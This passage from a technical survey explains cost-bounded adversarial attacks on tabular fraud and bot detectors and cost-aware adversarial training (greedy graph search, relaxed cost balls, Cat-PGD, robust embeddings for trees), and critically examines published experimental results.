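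Another remedy, which needs no extra queries, is to check each version for success as soon as its score arrives. The greedy search already queries the score of the card change in order to rate it, and that score, 0.40, is below the threshold. But the published algorithm checks for success only when it takes a version from the queue, so the search does not stop there. With the earlier check, it would find the card change in the first step.

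If the effects of the changes add up, checking single changes also guarantees at least half of the largest drop in score that the budget allows. Suppose the thief buys changes in order of value for money until the next one exceeds the remaining budget. Those purchases and that next change would together lower the score by at least as much as any affordable selection, so either the purchases or the next change alone must achieve at least half of the largest affordable drop. In the example, the purchases lower the score by 0.25 and the card lowers it by 0.50, which is the largest drop possible for $20. However, half of the largest drop may not be enough to evade a detector, and the guarantee doesn't hold when changes interact.

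### Three datasets and an assumed price list

Kireev and colleagues tested the greedy search on three datasets. TwitterBot has more than 3,400 Twitter accounts, described by 19 numeric features, and the attacker buys activity to make a bot look human. In IEEE-CIS, the attacker can change a payment's device type, email domain and card type. In HomeCredit, the attacker can change 28 of the 33 features the models use. They attacked logistic regression (which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability), gradient-boosted trees, and TabNet (a neural network designed for tables).

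The success rates count only inputs that the model labelled correctly before the attack, whereas S(ε), defined earlier, also includes inputs that the model mislabels without any attack.

The prices come from what Kireev and colleagues call hypothetical scenarios. A success rate at $10 applies only to an attacker who faces exactly those prices, and nobody has checked it against real fraud. They also treated the changeable features as independent and allowed any combination of values. Suppose a bank's records included the operating system. The bank could easily reject a payment that switched from an iPhone to an Android phone but still listed Apple's software, yet the search would count it as a success if the classifier let it through. Treating the features as independent tends to make the success rates too high, but limiting the attacker to three fields of a payment may make them too low.

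A separate experiment relaxed one restriction by letting the attacker also raise the payment amount, at a cost of $1 per dollar. The results against undefended models were not substantially different.

### What $10 and $30 buy

Averaged across the three models, the attack on IEEE-CIS succeeded against 45.32% of inputs with a budget of $10 and 56.57% with $30. An attacker with $10 can buy only the device and email changes, which cost $0.30 together, so about 45% of correct decisions could be reversed for 30 cents or less. With $30, the attacker can also buy the $20 card, which adds 11 percentage points.

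The average hides large differences between models. Almost every input could be turned into a successful attack on TabNet, with an average profit of $125. The success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 points lower, but that model was right only 62% of the time, compared with 77% for TabNet and 83% for the boosted trees. (These accuracies are far below the 96.5% that a program gets by approving every transaction in the full dataset. The test data were apparently balanced, since the paper's random baseline scores 50%.)

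On TwitterBot, the success rate was 80.24% with a $1,000 budget and 85.35% with a $10,000 budget. It fell to 21.63% when the attacker would spend no more on an account than its gain, which Kireev and colleagues set to the number of followers. This treats each follower as worth a dollar, and a different value per follower would give a different result. On IEEE-CIS, where the gain is the payment amount, the same rule gave a success rate of 56.22%, almost as high as with the $30 budget, so it seems that few payments were too small to justify buying a card.

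The average profit on HomeCredit was between $400,000 and $600,000 per successful application. These figures count the entire loan as profit, as if the borrower repaid none of it. Kireev and colleagues left out logistic regression on this dataset because it did no better than guessing.

### Other ratings and wider beams

Kireev and colleagues compared their rating with three others, all with a beam size of one. Basic greedy divides the new score, rather than the improvement in score, by the cost. Potential search also accounts for the remaining budget. The third rating, like A*, adds the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost, but it uses the classifier's score as the estimate. It therefore has none of the guarantees of the A* search that Kulynych and colleagues used. The table gives success rates as percentages.

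| Rating | IEEE-CIS, $10 | IEEE-CIS, $30 | IEEE-CIS, no limit | TwitterBot, $1,000 | TwitterBot, $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Greedy | 45.32 | 56.57 | 68.20 | 80.24 | 85.35 |
| A* | 42.37 | 55.62 | 53.47 | 77.56 | 84.45 |
| Potential search | 45.32 | 55.14 | not applicable | 79.95 | 85.19 |
| Basic greedy | 42.37 | 55.46 | 53.82 | 80.40 | 85.04 |

At any fixed budget, the choice of rating changes the success rate by less than three points. Removing the $30 limit raises the success rate of Universal Greedy by almost 12 points and slightly lowers the other two. This is harder to explain, because all three changes to a payment together cost $20.30, so an attacker with $30 can already make them all and more money should make no difference.

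The same number complicates the comparison of beam sizes. Kireev and colleagues write that the success rates for beams of 1, 10 and 100 agree to within a percentage point. Their results for IEEE-CIS support this at spending limits of $10 and $30, but not when the attacker has no limit.

| Beam size | $10 | $30 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.32% | 56.57% | 68.20% |
| 10 | 45.32% | 56.01% | 56.01% |
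| 100 | 45.32% | 56.53% | 56.53% |

The two wider beams have the same rate at $30 as with unlimited money, as expected from the price list. The paper doesn't explain the 68.20%, which is probably an error or from a different set of inputs. Without that figure, the evidence that greedy search does as well as a wider beam is consistent.

It is also weak evidence, because these budgets can't produce the failure in the $20 example. The attacker can afford both cheap changes but no card with $10, and everything with $30, so an early purchase never uses up money needed later in the search. A $20 budget would have been a harder test.

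A wider beam would have increased running time by much less than the proportional increase that the paper describes. At $10, where all three beams succeeded equally often, the reported ratios of success to running time imply that a beam of 10 took 1.8 times as long as the greedy search and a beam of 100 took 5.7 times as long.

Beam width determined whether the search found attacks in *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (Si and Zhang, 2026), which studied software that infers a text transformation from a few examples, such as extracting the first name from a full name. The attacker corrupts some of the examples so that the software infers the wrong rule. On tasks that could withstand one corrupted example, greedy search missed every attack that used two, while exact search and a beam of 32 both found them. Si and Zhang warn that reporting only greedy attacks may lead researchers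 to conclude wrongly that a task is robust.

This search rates a partial attack by the damage it has done so far. If the first corruption does no damage, a greedy search presumably has nothing to guide its choice. The problem should be less severe in fraud detection, because a fraud score usually moves before the decision flips. It could still arise with tree models, whose scores stay constant until a feature crosses a threshold.

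### Against gradients and against the true minimum

Kireev and colleagues also adapted PGD to their costs, using a weighted L1 limit and converting the results back into real categories. PGD needs gradients, so they could run it only against TabNet. It had full access to the model, while the greedy search used only the model's scores. Even so, with either 100 or 1,000 steps, PGD succeeded less often than the greedy search at every budget they tried, and its successful attacks cost more.

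Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely like for like, because earlier attacks assume a different kind of cost. The dataset also favoured the graph search. All three fields that the attacker can change in IEEE-CIS are categorical, which is the hardest case for a method like PGD that moves in small steps. TwitterBot, which has only numeric features, would have been a better test of PGD. They say the results there were equivalent, but they don't report them.

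Uniform-cost search always finds the cheapest attack, so it provides a baseline for the greedy search. Against TabNet, the greedy attacks cost 1.03 times the minimum on average. Across all models, the average was 1.80 times the minimum and the median was 1, so at least half of the attacks were as cheap as possible. A few cost more than 100 times the minimum, and such outliers raise the average considerably. If eight attacks in a thousand cost 100 times the minimum and the rest cost exactly the minimum, the average is about 1.8.

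With the IEEE-CIS prices, an attack can cost over 100 times the minimum only if it includes buying a card when a new device or a new email address alone would have been enough. This can happen when changes interact. For example, a new email address might get a payment through on its own but not once the device has changed too. A search that changes the device first may then add a card, for a total of $20.10 instead of $0.20. The ratios include only successful attacks, so they leave out complete failures like that of the thief with $20.

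Greedy search can return an attack that costs more than necessary or fail to find one, so a defender should prefer exact search where it is fast enough. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, for example, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) ran uniform-cost search over 30 three-valued features in a median of 0.3 seconds per website.

Kireev and colleagues, who reuse the greedy search to test their models in a 2023 paper, report that it takes between 1 and 10 seconds per input. That is fast enough to evaluate a finished classifier on a few thousand inputs, but adversarial training needs new attacks on every training example in each pass through the data. For 100,000 examples, one pass would take between 28 hours and 12 days if the searches ran one after another.

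## 2022 to 2023: putting a cost in place of the norm in adversarial training

To make a classifier more expensive to fool, a defender can train it against an attacker with a budget. Kireev and colleagues took the min-max formula that Mądry and colleagues had used for images and replaced the distance limit with a cost limit:

min_θ E[ max ℓ(f_θ(x'), y) over all x' ∈ 𝓕(x, y) with c(x, x') ≤ ε ].

The inner maximum is now the surrogate form of the cost-bounded objective, and θ again stands for the classifier's parameters.

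Greedy graph search is far too slow to generate attacks during training, because each update of θ changes the classifier, so the defender has to search again. Kireev and colleagues trained their fraud detectors for 400 passes through the data. Searching for attacks on 100,000 payments in all 400 passes would take between 15 months and nearly 13 years.

Xu, He and colleagues (2022) point out in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* that search-based attacks handle one training example at a time, while gradient-based attacks can handle a whole batch. A search also takes more computation as the number of features and categories grows. PGD with 20 steps needs 20 gradient computations per batch, whether the attacker can change 3 fields or 28.

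PGD moves in small steps, so it can't search a set of separate, real payments. During training, Kireev and colleagues therefore let the attacker search a larger, continuous set that contains every affordable payment and many points that are not.

### A price for every point in between

The relaxation uses an encoding φ, which turns each input into a list of numbers, and a relaxed cost c̄, which assigns a cost to any change in those numbers, including changes that do not lead to a real payment. During training, the attacker may move to any point whose relaxed cost is within the budget. The set of these points must be convex (a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it) so that every point outside the set has a single nearest point within it.

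The relaxed cost must also satisfy a condition. For every affordable x',

c̄(φ(x), φ(x')) ≤ c(x, x').

If the relaxed price of a new email address were $0.30 and the real price $0.20, a thief with $0.25 could make a change that the defender had never trained against. If the relaxed price is too low, the defender trains against some changes that the thief can't afford. Because the total cost is a sum over features, satisfying the condition for each feature separately is enough.

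For a categorical feature, Kireev and colleagues use one-hot encoding and the relaxed cost

c̄ᵢ = mᵢ · ½‖φᵢ(xᵢ') − φᵢ(xᵢ)‖₁,

where mᵢ is the price of the cheapest change away from the current value. A complete switch has an L1 distance of 2, so it costs mᵢ, whichever new value the attacker picks.

If every value must share one price, the condition requires the lowest price, which can be far too low for some values. In a price list from Kireev and colleagues' 2023 paper, a yahoo.com address costs $0.12 from an online shop, while an earthlink.net address costs about $50 because the thief has to pay for an internet service. Under the 2022 formula, both cost $0.12. A detector trained against a $1 attacker would then learn to disregard earthlink.net addresses, even though no thief with $1 could get one. The 2022 experiments avoided this problem by using a price of $0.20 for every email domain.

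Numeric features have two prices per unit, one for raising the value and one for lowering it:

c̄ⱼ = cⱼ₊ · (increase) + cⱼ₋ · (decrease).

At most one of the two terms is above zero. Separate prices for increases and decreases are useful for a feature such as the number of email addresses a bank has seen on one device. The attacker can raise this number cheaply by registering more addresses, but can't lower it, because the earlier ones are in the bank's records. A defender can represent this with a very high price for decreases. The prices can also differ from one original input to another.

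A flat fee fits this formula poorly. Suppose a fake payslip costs $10 and can show any income up to $100,000 above the real one. To satisfy the condition, the relaxed price can be at most $10 per $100,000, or one hundredth of a cent per dollar. During training, an attacker with $1 could then claim an extra $10,000 of income, even though a real attacker would need $10 to buy the payslip.

Some costs that aren't proportional to the change still fit after a change of scale. If the cost has the form

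c(x, x') = K · |ψ(x) − ψ(x')|

for an invertible function ψ, the right encoding is φ = ψ. The relaxed cost is then K times the distance between the encoded values. For the credit-score example, ψ(x) = log₂(1 − x) and K = $10,000, so the network receives the score on this logarithmic scale. For an exponential cost, K · |eˣ − eˣ'|, the encoding is eˣ. (Kireev and colleagues print the inverse function, ln x, for this case, apparently by mistake, since their credit-score example uses ψ itself.)

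Adding up the features gives the set that the training attacker can reach:

B̃ = { φ(x) + δ : total relaxed cost of δ ≤ ε }.

Kireev and colleagues use the term "cost ball" for the set of inputs an attacker can reach within the spending limit. With two numeric features, it is a diamond around the original input, longer in the direction of the feature that costs less to change. If raising a value costs more than lowering it, the diamond extends further below the original value than above it.

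### Getting back within budget

After each gradient step, the attacker may have overspent. Projection replaces the proposed change δ with the nearest change u that costs at most ε. If wᵢ is the price per unit of feature i, the answer has the form

uᵢ = sign(δᵢ) · max( |δᵢ| − λwᵢ, 0 ).

Each feature moves back towards its original value by λ times its price. Expensive features move back further because each unit of movement back saves more money. The same λ applies to all features and is chosen so that the total cost is exactly ε.

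Take a proposed change of δ = (3, 2) with prices (1, 2) and a budget of 4.5.

1. The change costs 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, which is 2.5 too much.
2. Moving feature i back by λwᵢ saves λwᵢ². The two features together save λ(1² + 2²) = 5λ, so λ has to be 0.5.
3. The first feature moves back by 0.5 and the second by 1. The result is (2.5, 1), which costs 2.5 + 2 = 4.5.

An ordinary L1 projection with the same limit prices both features at 1 per unit. By that measure the proposed change has size 5, so the projection takes 0.25 off each feature and returns (2.75, 1.75). At the real prices this costs 6.25, well over the budget of 4.5. Erdemir and colleagues' method of shrinking the whole change by one factor would keep the cost at 4.5, but it gives (1.93, 1.29), which is further from the proposed change than (2.5, 1).

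The formula can push a small change past zero. With δ = (3, 0.2), the same prices and a budget of 2, the first two steps give λ = 0.28, and the second feature would end at −0.36. The projection sets that feature to zero and recomputes λ from the first feature alone, which gives (2, 0). With many features, sorting them by |δᵢ|/wᵢ shows which to set to zero, because those with the lowest ratios reach zero first.

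When increases and decreases have separate prices, the method needs one price for each feature before it starts. The sign of the proposed change determines which price to use, because projection never turns an increase into a decrease or the reverse. If δᵢ were positive and the nearest affordable change u had a negative uᵢ, replacing only uᵢ with zero would give a cheaper change, since leaving a feature alone costs nothing. The new change would also be closer to δ, since zero lies between uᵢ and δᵢ, so u could not have been the nearest affordable change. The same argument works with the signs reversed.

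Kireev and colleagues' proof flips the sign of uᵢ instead of setting it to zero. This brings the point closer but may break the budget. If a decrease costs $0.10 and an increase costs $20, flipping a decrease into an increase makes that part of the change 200 times as expensive. The claim is still true, and setting uᵢ to zero repairs the proof.

Their printed algorithm has two other errors that would affect anyone who copied it. It omits the absolute values, so it would cancel every decrease. It also omits the factor of ½ for one-hot entries, so switching cards completely would cost $40 instead of $20. That would violate the condition on the relaxed cost, and a defender who trained with a $30 budget would leave out a card that a real thief with $30 could buy.

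### The training loop

With a fast projection, the rest is close to standard PGD training. For each batch of examples, the defender does the following.

1. Encode every example and start with δ = 0.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to δ.
3. Replace δ with δ + α · g/‖g‖₁.
4. Project δ onto the cost ball.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken n steps.
6. Update θ to lower the average loss on the changed examples.

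Kireev and colleagues used n = 20 and a step size of α = 2ε/n, so a $10 budget gives α = 1. Their attacker uses both the signs and the sizes of the gradient's components, while Mądry and colleagues' attacker used only the signs. For a gradient of (2.0, −0.3), the step is 0.87α in the first direction and −0.13α in the second.

Prices do not affect the direction of the step. If the score depends mostly on the card type, the attacker moves mostly towards a new card, and the projection then undoes most of that movement because cards are expensive.

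With twenty attack steps and one update, each batch takes about 21 times as much computation as in ordinary training. *DeepTrust* (2025), a study of Android malware detection, addressed the same problem by adapting a faster form of adversarial training to features that are either 0 or 1. Its training attack adds up discrete changes, which avoids fractional values.

The loop also works for the utility-bounded attacker if each payment has its own budget, equal to the gain minus the smallest acceptable profit τ, or zero if that is negative. With τ = $20, a $15 payment has a budget of zero, so the network receives it unaltered.

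### Half a stolen card

The continuous set contains attacks that nobody could carry out. For a thief with $10, the best real attack on the payment that scores 0.90 is still the $0.30 disguise, which lowers the score to 0.65 but leaves the payment flagged. The thief can't use the remaining $9.70 because a card costs $20.

In the relaxed problem, $9.70 buys 48.5% of a $20 card. The card feature becomes (0.515, 0.485), about half Visa and half Mastercard. If part of a change has a proportional effect on the score, the result is

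0.90 − 0.10 − 0.15 − 0.485 × 0.50 = 0.4075,

and the payment passes. The relaxed attacker needs only $6.30 to reach the threshold of 0.5, while a real thief needs $20. Buying the best value for money first made the greedy search fail in the $20 example, but it is the optimal strategy for anyone who can buy fractions.

PGD finds this attack within a few steps. For simplicity, one number represents the share of each change that the attacker has bought. The gradient is proportional to the reductions of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.50, so a first step of length 1 buys 13% of the device change, 20% of the email change and 67% of the card change. This costs $13.39. The projection brings the cost back within the budget almost entirely by reducing the card share, which falls to 50%. Later steps increase the shares of the two cheap changes, and after about eight steps the attacker has both in full and 48.5% of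 the card change.

A defender who trains against this attacker has to make the score depend less on the card type, even though no thief with $10 can change the card type. This discards information that would have helped catch fraud.

This calculation assumes that the attacker can buy at most 100% of any change. The set that Kireev and colleagues defined in 2022 has no such limit, so $10 would pay for the $0.10 device change 100 times over, giving an entry of 100 for the new device and −99 for the old one. Twenty steps of the training attack would not get that far. The attacker can also raise the entry for the new device without lowering the old one, for half the price, which describes a payment made from two devices at once. No real training data lies near such points, so the network's scores there mean little.

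Attacks on trained models have the same problem. Silva and colleagues found that an attack without one-hot constraints produced values of up to 247,739 in a categorical feature whose entries should sum to 1. *CaFA* (2025), a later attack on tabular classifiers, keeps exactly one entry of each categorical feature at 1.

### An upper bound that PGD only estimates

The relaxed set contains every affordable real payment, so its highest loss is at least as high as any loss a real attacker with that budget can cause. For two classes and base-2 cross-entropy, a loss of 1 corresponds to the threshold. If a defender could compute the exact relaxed maximum for a payment and it was below 1, that would prove that no affordable change gets the payment through.

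PGD finds some point in the relaxed set rather than computing this maximum, and the loss there may be lower than the highest loss the real attacker can reach. The last row of the table shows a search that stopped too early.

| Attack with $10 | Changes | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best real attack | Device and email | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Best relaxed attack, at most 100% of each change | Device, email and 48.5% of a card | 0.41 | 1.30 |
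| PGD that stops early | Device | 0.80 | 0.32 |

The exact relaxed maximum of 1.30 is safely above the real maximum of 0.62, but the PGD result of 0.32 is below it. A defender who sees only the PGD result can't tell whether it is above or below the real maximum.

The error can hide a successful attack. Suppose the thief has $20 and the card feature has no effect on the network's score until the entry for the new card rises above one half. The gradient for the card is then zero at the start, so PGD may select the device and email changes instead and stop at a score of 0.65. A real thief who buys the card gets through. Training therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, even if the loss falls steadily, and the defender still has to test the finished classifier with real changes. Kireev and colleagues did this with their graph search, which can also miss attacks but never counts a fractional change,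 such as half a card, as a success.

Xu and colleagues treat the fractions as probabilities, so an entry of 0.485 is the probability that the attacker switches to that category. The attacker searches for the probabilities that give the highest average loss, then draws inputs from them, so every final input has whole categories. Drawing a category has no gradient, so the search uses a softened draw, the Gumbel-softmax, which can be made as close to a whole category as needed.

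They limit the number of changed features, not the cost. They try to keep the probability of changing too many features small, and in practice they approximate this with a penalty that grows as the original values become less likely. A new device and a new card incur the same penalty. Even if the penalty included prices, choosing whole categories would not guarantee that each attack stays within budget. A thief who always makes the two cheap changes and buys a card 48.5% of the time spends $10 on average, but each payment costs either $0.30 or $20.30.

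A defender can also train without running an attack. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data*, add a penalty to training that makes the classifier less sensitive to categorical features. They report that accuracy under attack is, on average, about 0.4% to 12.2% higher than with the best earlier training methods.

### Cat-PGD: a tighter set

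In 2023, Kireev and Troncoso, now working with Andriushchenko and Flammarion, kept PGD and made the relaxed set smaller. Their method, Cat-PGD, changes both the costs and the set's shape.

Each feature now has a **cost matrix**, in which the entry in row j and column k is the cost of changing value j to value k. The diagonal is zero, and the cost of an impossible change is infinite. One of Kireev and colleagues' examples, from a dataset of bank account applications, is a feature that records whether the applicant's email address is free or paid.

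| From | To free | To paid |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | $10 |
| Paid | $0.10 | $0 |

The weights of the L1 distance come from the row for the current value. For an applicant with a free address, the weights are 0 for "free" and 10 for "paid", so switching to a paid address costs $10, as it should. The published formula, read literally, uses the column instead of the row. The two are the same when prices are symmetric, but here the column would price the switch at $0.10.

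A matrix can hold very different kinds of prices. Changing the city of a card purchase costs $0.10 per kilometre, a low estimate of the thief's fare to travel there. A stolen Visa or Mastercard costs $20, and a less common Discover or American Express card costs $25. Kireev and colleagues also sort each numeric feature into ten bands and treat the bands as categories, which makes flat fees easy to represent. For example, a fake payslip can cost $10 whichever income band it shows.

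The new shape comes from requiring the one-hot entries of each feature to be non-negative and sum to 1. The points that meet both limits form a simplex. An attacker can no longer apply a device change 100 times over, or make a payment from two complete devices.

PGD therefore has to find the nearest point that meets both the simplex limits and the budget. Each is easy to satisfy separately, but adjusting a point to satisfy one can make it violate the other. Suppose a gradient step takes the card feature from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.7), a new card costs $20, and the budget is $5.

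1. The nearest point on the simplex is (0.6, 0.4). It contains 40% of a new card and costs $8.
2. Projecting onto the cost ball lowers the second entry to 0.25. The result, (0.6, 0.25), costs $5, but its entries sum to 0.85.
3. Returning to the simplex gives (0.675, 0.325), which costs $6.50.

Further rounds approach (0.75, 0.25), which meets both limits. Alternating projections this way finds a point in both sets, but it may not be the one nearest the starting point. Dykstra's algorithm fixes this by storing what each projection removed and adding it back before the next projection onto the same set. Kireev and colleagues run 20 rounds of it in each PGD step. The extra rounds need only simple arithmetic, with no further gradients from the network.

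Cat-PGD still allows fractional purchases. The card feature (0.515, 0.485) has no negative entries, sums to 1 and costs $9.70, so the relaxed thief with $10 can still reach 0.4075. Kireev and colleagues describe their set as the convex hull of the one-hot vectors and the tightest convex relaxation. This is correct for the categories alone, but with a budget, the tightest convex set would contain only mixtures of payments that the thief can afford. No payment available for $10 includes a new card, so no mixture would contain any part of one.

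The attacker can buy a fraction of even an impossible change. Kireev and colleagues cap prices at $10,000 to avoid numerical trouble, so their largest budget on the card fraud data, $100, buys 1% of an email address that nobody can register, which is too little to matter much. Buying half a card matters more, and a defender could prevent it by deleting, before training starts, every value that costs more than the whole budget. Some fractions would remain, since an attacker with $0.25 could still buy the device change and 75% of the email change.

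The tighter set also doesn't make PGD's estimate a guarantee. When Kireev and colleagues trained on IEEE-CIS with a budget of $100, accuracy under attack on the test data rose from 51.5% after one pass to 61.2% after 15, then fell to 52.1% after 30. They call this catastrophic overfitting and dealt with it by stopping training earlier. The network may have learned the training examples too closely, or it may have learned to resist the PGD attack without resisting real ones, and their figures don't show which.

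### Passing the protection on to trees

Cat-PGD requires gradients, which the decision trees used in many fraud detectors don't have. Kireev and colleagues therefore adversarially trained a neural network and transferred part of what it had learned to the trees.

The network's first layer replaces each category with a short list of numbers called an **embedding**. An equal mix of two card types becomes a point about halfway between their embeddings. If a thief can switch cheaply between gmail.com and yahoo.com, adversarial training favors placing the two domains' embeddings close together, so that the switch hardly affects the score. A domain that is expensive to switch to can stay further away.

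The method has three steps.

1. **Train the embeddings.** The defender alternates between two kinds of update. The rest of the network learns from unaltered data, while the embeddings learn from examples that Cat-PGD has changed. The protection therefore has to come from the embeddings. Ordinary adversarial training, in which all layers learn from the changed examples, can leave much of it in later layers that the trees never receive.
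2. **Merge the close ones.** The defender groups embeddings that lie within a chosen distance of each other and replaces each group with its average.
3. **Train the trees.** Standard software builds the trees from the merged embeddings, with no further attacks.

The second step is necessary because a tree can put a threshold between two numbers however close they are. It can treat gmail.com and yahoo.com completely differently even if their values are 0.50 and 0.51. On the bank-account data, boosted one-question trees classified 48.3% of cases correctly under attack without merging and up to 70.9% with it. Merging random embeddings gave no such benefit, so training the embeddings matters as well.

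Kireev and colleagues used first-layer embeddings because later layers discard information, and trees often use the original features better than a neural network does. On IEEE-CIS without an attack, a random forest was 83.0% accurate with first-layer embeddings and 78.8% accurate with last-layer embeddings.

Merging gives protection that doesn't depend on how well PGD searched. If two email domains have the same embedding, the trees receive the same numbers for both, so no thief can gain anything by switching between them. This guarantee only covers switches within a group. A thief who can afford a domain from another group may still get through, because merging doesn't take prices into account.

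Merging also treats two values as interchangeable when an attacker can afford to change only one into the other. A thief with $1 can replace a paid email address with a free one but can't do the reverse, so a paid address remains good evidence of an honest applicant. If the two embeddings are in the same group, the trees can no longer use that evidence.

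## What cost-bounded training achieved in experiments

Training against an attacker with a budget makes a classifier harder to fool but somewhat less accurate, because it learns to rely less on anything the attacker could fake. Kireev and colleagues measured both effects in 2022 by training TabNet networks on IEEE-CIS and HomeCredit. For IEEE-CIS they used budgets of $1, $3, $10 and $30, and minimum profits τ between $0 and $500. For HomeCredit the budgets ran from $1 to $10,000 and the minimum profits from $300,000 to $800,000. They used 20 PGD steps for the attack during training, then attacked the finished networks with greedy graph search.

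### Two models to beat

Kireev and colleagues compared the defended networks with an ordinary, undefended network and with one they trained and used with zeros in place of every feature the attacker could change. Nothing the attacker does can affect this second network.

| Accuracy without an attack | TwitterBot | IEEE-CIS | HomeCredit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.775 | 0.755 | 0.680 |
| Changeable features blanked | 0.773 | 0.685 | 0.556 |
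| Guessing | 0.566 | 0.500 | 0.501 |

A defence is useless if it is easier to fool than the undefended network, which is normally at least as accurate, or if it is less accurate than the blanked network, which can't be fooled at all. On IEEE-CIS, a useful defence therefore has to score between 0.685 and 0.755.

Kireev and colleagues didn't test their training on TwitterBot, because dropping the features that bots can buy lowers the detector's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, so a better defence could add little. On HomeCredit, dropping the features that attackers can change removes 28 of the 33 features and most of the network's advantage over guessing, so a better defence would be much more useful.

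### Four pairings of defender and attacker

A defender may prepare for an attacker with a fixed budget but face one who wants a minimum profit, or the reverse. Kireev and colleagues tested all four combinations of expected and actual attacker.

| Defender trained against | Actual attacker | IEEE-CIS | HomeCredit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | Fixed budget | Substantial success and profit only above the assumed budget | Same |
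| Minimum profit | Minimum profit | Success only for attackers who accept less profit than assumed | Similar, but with gaps when the assumed profit was below $500,000 |
| Minimum profit | Fixed budget | More robust than undefended | More robust, with a larger effect |
| Fixed budget | Minimum profit | More robust as the training budget rises, but too inaccurate at $30 | Little better than undefended |

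An attacker who accepts a smaller profit is more dangerous because they can spend more. For example, if a defender assumes that thieves want a profit of at least $50, training attacks on a $60 payment are limited to $10, enough for a new device and email address. A thief who accepts a $10 profit can spend $50, enough to buy a card as well.

The failure at $30 on IEEE-CIS was predictable from the price list, because a thief can give a payment any combination of device, email domain and card for $20.30. If a detector flags some of these combinations and passes others among payments that agree in every other field, every thief will switch to a combination that passes, while honest customers with a flagged one still get stopped. The detector would do better to pass the whole group. Under attack, therefore, no detector can beat the best one that ignores the three fields. Training with a $30 budget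 can at most match a well-trained blanked network, and it takes far more computation. In the experiment it did worse, perhaps because the relaxation also made the network resist impossible attacks.

On HomeCredit, fixed-budget training barely helped against profit-seekers, and a network trained with a $4,000 budget even increased their profit. Kireev and colleagues conclude that such training is not effective against an attacker with a different objective. That conclusion is too general, since fixed-budget training did work against profit-seekers on IEEE-CIS. A simpler explanation is that the HomeCredit training budgets were too small, which may have mattered more than the choice of objective. An attacker who wants at least $10,000 from a $500,000 loan can spend $490,000, while the largest training budget listed was $10,000. On IEEE-CIS, $30 was already enough to buy everything a profit-seeker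 could want.

The increase in profit at $4,000 also needs careful interpretation, because the paper reports the average profit per successful attack. Suppose attackers get five loans of $200,000 and five of $800,000, at negligible cost. Their average profit is $500,000. A defence that blocks only the small loans raises the average to $800,000, even though the total falls from $5 million to $4 million.

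At the same accuracy, minimum-profit training consistently left profit-seeking attackers with less profit than fixed-budget training did. Against attackers with fixed budgets, fixed-budget training did better when the budget was small, and minimum-profit training did better when it was largest. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend minimum-profit training to a defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants.

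Even a very lenient version helped on HomeCredit. With τ set to $1 million, training leaves every loan below that amount unaltered, yet the attack success rate fell by 40% with no loss of accuracy. (Neither this setting nor the $4,000 budget is in the paper's own list of training parameters, which would complicate an exact replication.)

### When the attacker can raise the gain

These experiments assumed that the attacker's changes don't affect the gain. Kireev and colleagues also tested the defended IEEE-CIS networks against thieves who could raise the payment amount at $1 per dollar. If the thief raises it by a dollars, the profit is

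(g + a) − (c + a) = g − c,

so a change of any size pays for itself. A profit-seeker can use the amount freely to influence the score, whereas the training attack could not touch it.

Fixed-budget training gave much the same results as before. Minimum-profit training was still better than no defence, but a lower τ no longer reliably made the defence stronger, and some networks trained for a high τ were more robust than networks trained for a low one. Kireev and colleagues suspect the cause is the fixed gain assumed in training. They also write that dropping this assumption does not significantly affect their results, which is fair for the attacks on undefended models but not for this defence. A bank using minimum-profit training would need to let the training attack change the payment amount.

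### The 2023 benchmark

In 2023, Kireev and colleagues set out to build a standard test for attackers with money to spend. They objected that earlier studies of robust trees had used data such as breast cancer records, where the patient has no reason to fool the classifier and no obvious way to change an image taken by a doctor. They chose three large datasets with a financial motive:

- **IEEE-CIS**, the payment data from the 2022 experiments;
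- **Bank Account Fraud (BAF)**, with 1 million applications;
- **Credit**, with about 20 million simulated card purchases.

The experiments used datasets balanced so that half the cases were fraudulent, and only the fraudsters attacked. Accuracy under attack therefore covers both unaltered honest cases and fraudulent cases that the attacker altered where possible. An accuracy near 40% can mean that the detector classifies four fifths of honest cases correctly and catches almost no fraud.

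The first experiment compared TabNet networks trained with Cat-PGD and with the 2022 method at a range of budgets. The networks trained with Cat-PGD were more accurate at every budget, both with and without an attack, and the gain was larger without one. For IEEE-CIS, accuracy fell steeply as the budget rose to $1, because the attacker could afford cheap email domains. It then stayed level until the attacker could also afford the expensive domains, when it fell again.

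Kireev and colleagues attribute the improvement to a better description of the attacker. Cat-PGD has a separate price for each pair of values and a tighter relaxed set. Because the comparison changed both at once, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

An appendix gives exact figures for one budget per dataset. Each pair below is the accuracy in percent without and with an attack.

| Dataset and budget | Undefended TabNet | Trained with Cat-PGD | Break-even share |
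|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, $10 | 79.0 / 40.1 | 74.9 / 72.6 | 11% |
| BAF, $1 | 75.5 / 48.3 | 70.9 / 70.4 | 17% |
| Credit, $100 | 83.1 / 70.6 | 72.8 / 72.6 | 84% |

The last column is a calculation from these figures. If a share p of fraudsters attack, accuracy falls by p times the difference between the two numbers in a pair. For IEEE-CIS the two networks are equally accurate when

79.0 − 38.9p = 74.9 − 2.3p,

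which gives p = 0.11. The defence pays off there if more than about one fraudster in nine adapts to the detector. On Credit, more than four in five would have to, because training gained 2 points under attack and cost more than 10 without one.

These break-even shares apply to balanced data. In the original IEEE-CIS data, only 3.5% of payments are fraudulent, so errors on honest customers matter far more, and the published figures don't separate these errors from missed fraud. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that in some applications even a small drop in accuracy could cost more than the attacks do.

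### Trees with robust embeddings

The embeddings from these networks protected trees well on two of the three datasets. The table compares ordinary trees with trees trained on merged embeddings at the same budgets. LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used gradient-boosting programs, and boosted stumps are trees with a single split each.

| Trees | IEEE-CIS, ordinary | IEEE-CIS, embeddings | BAF, ordinary | BAF, embeddings | Credit, ordinary | Credit, embeddings |
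|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
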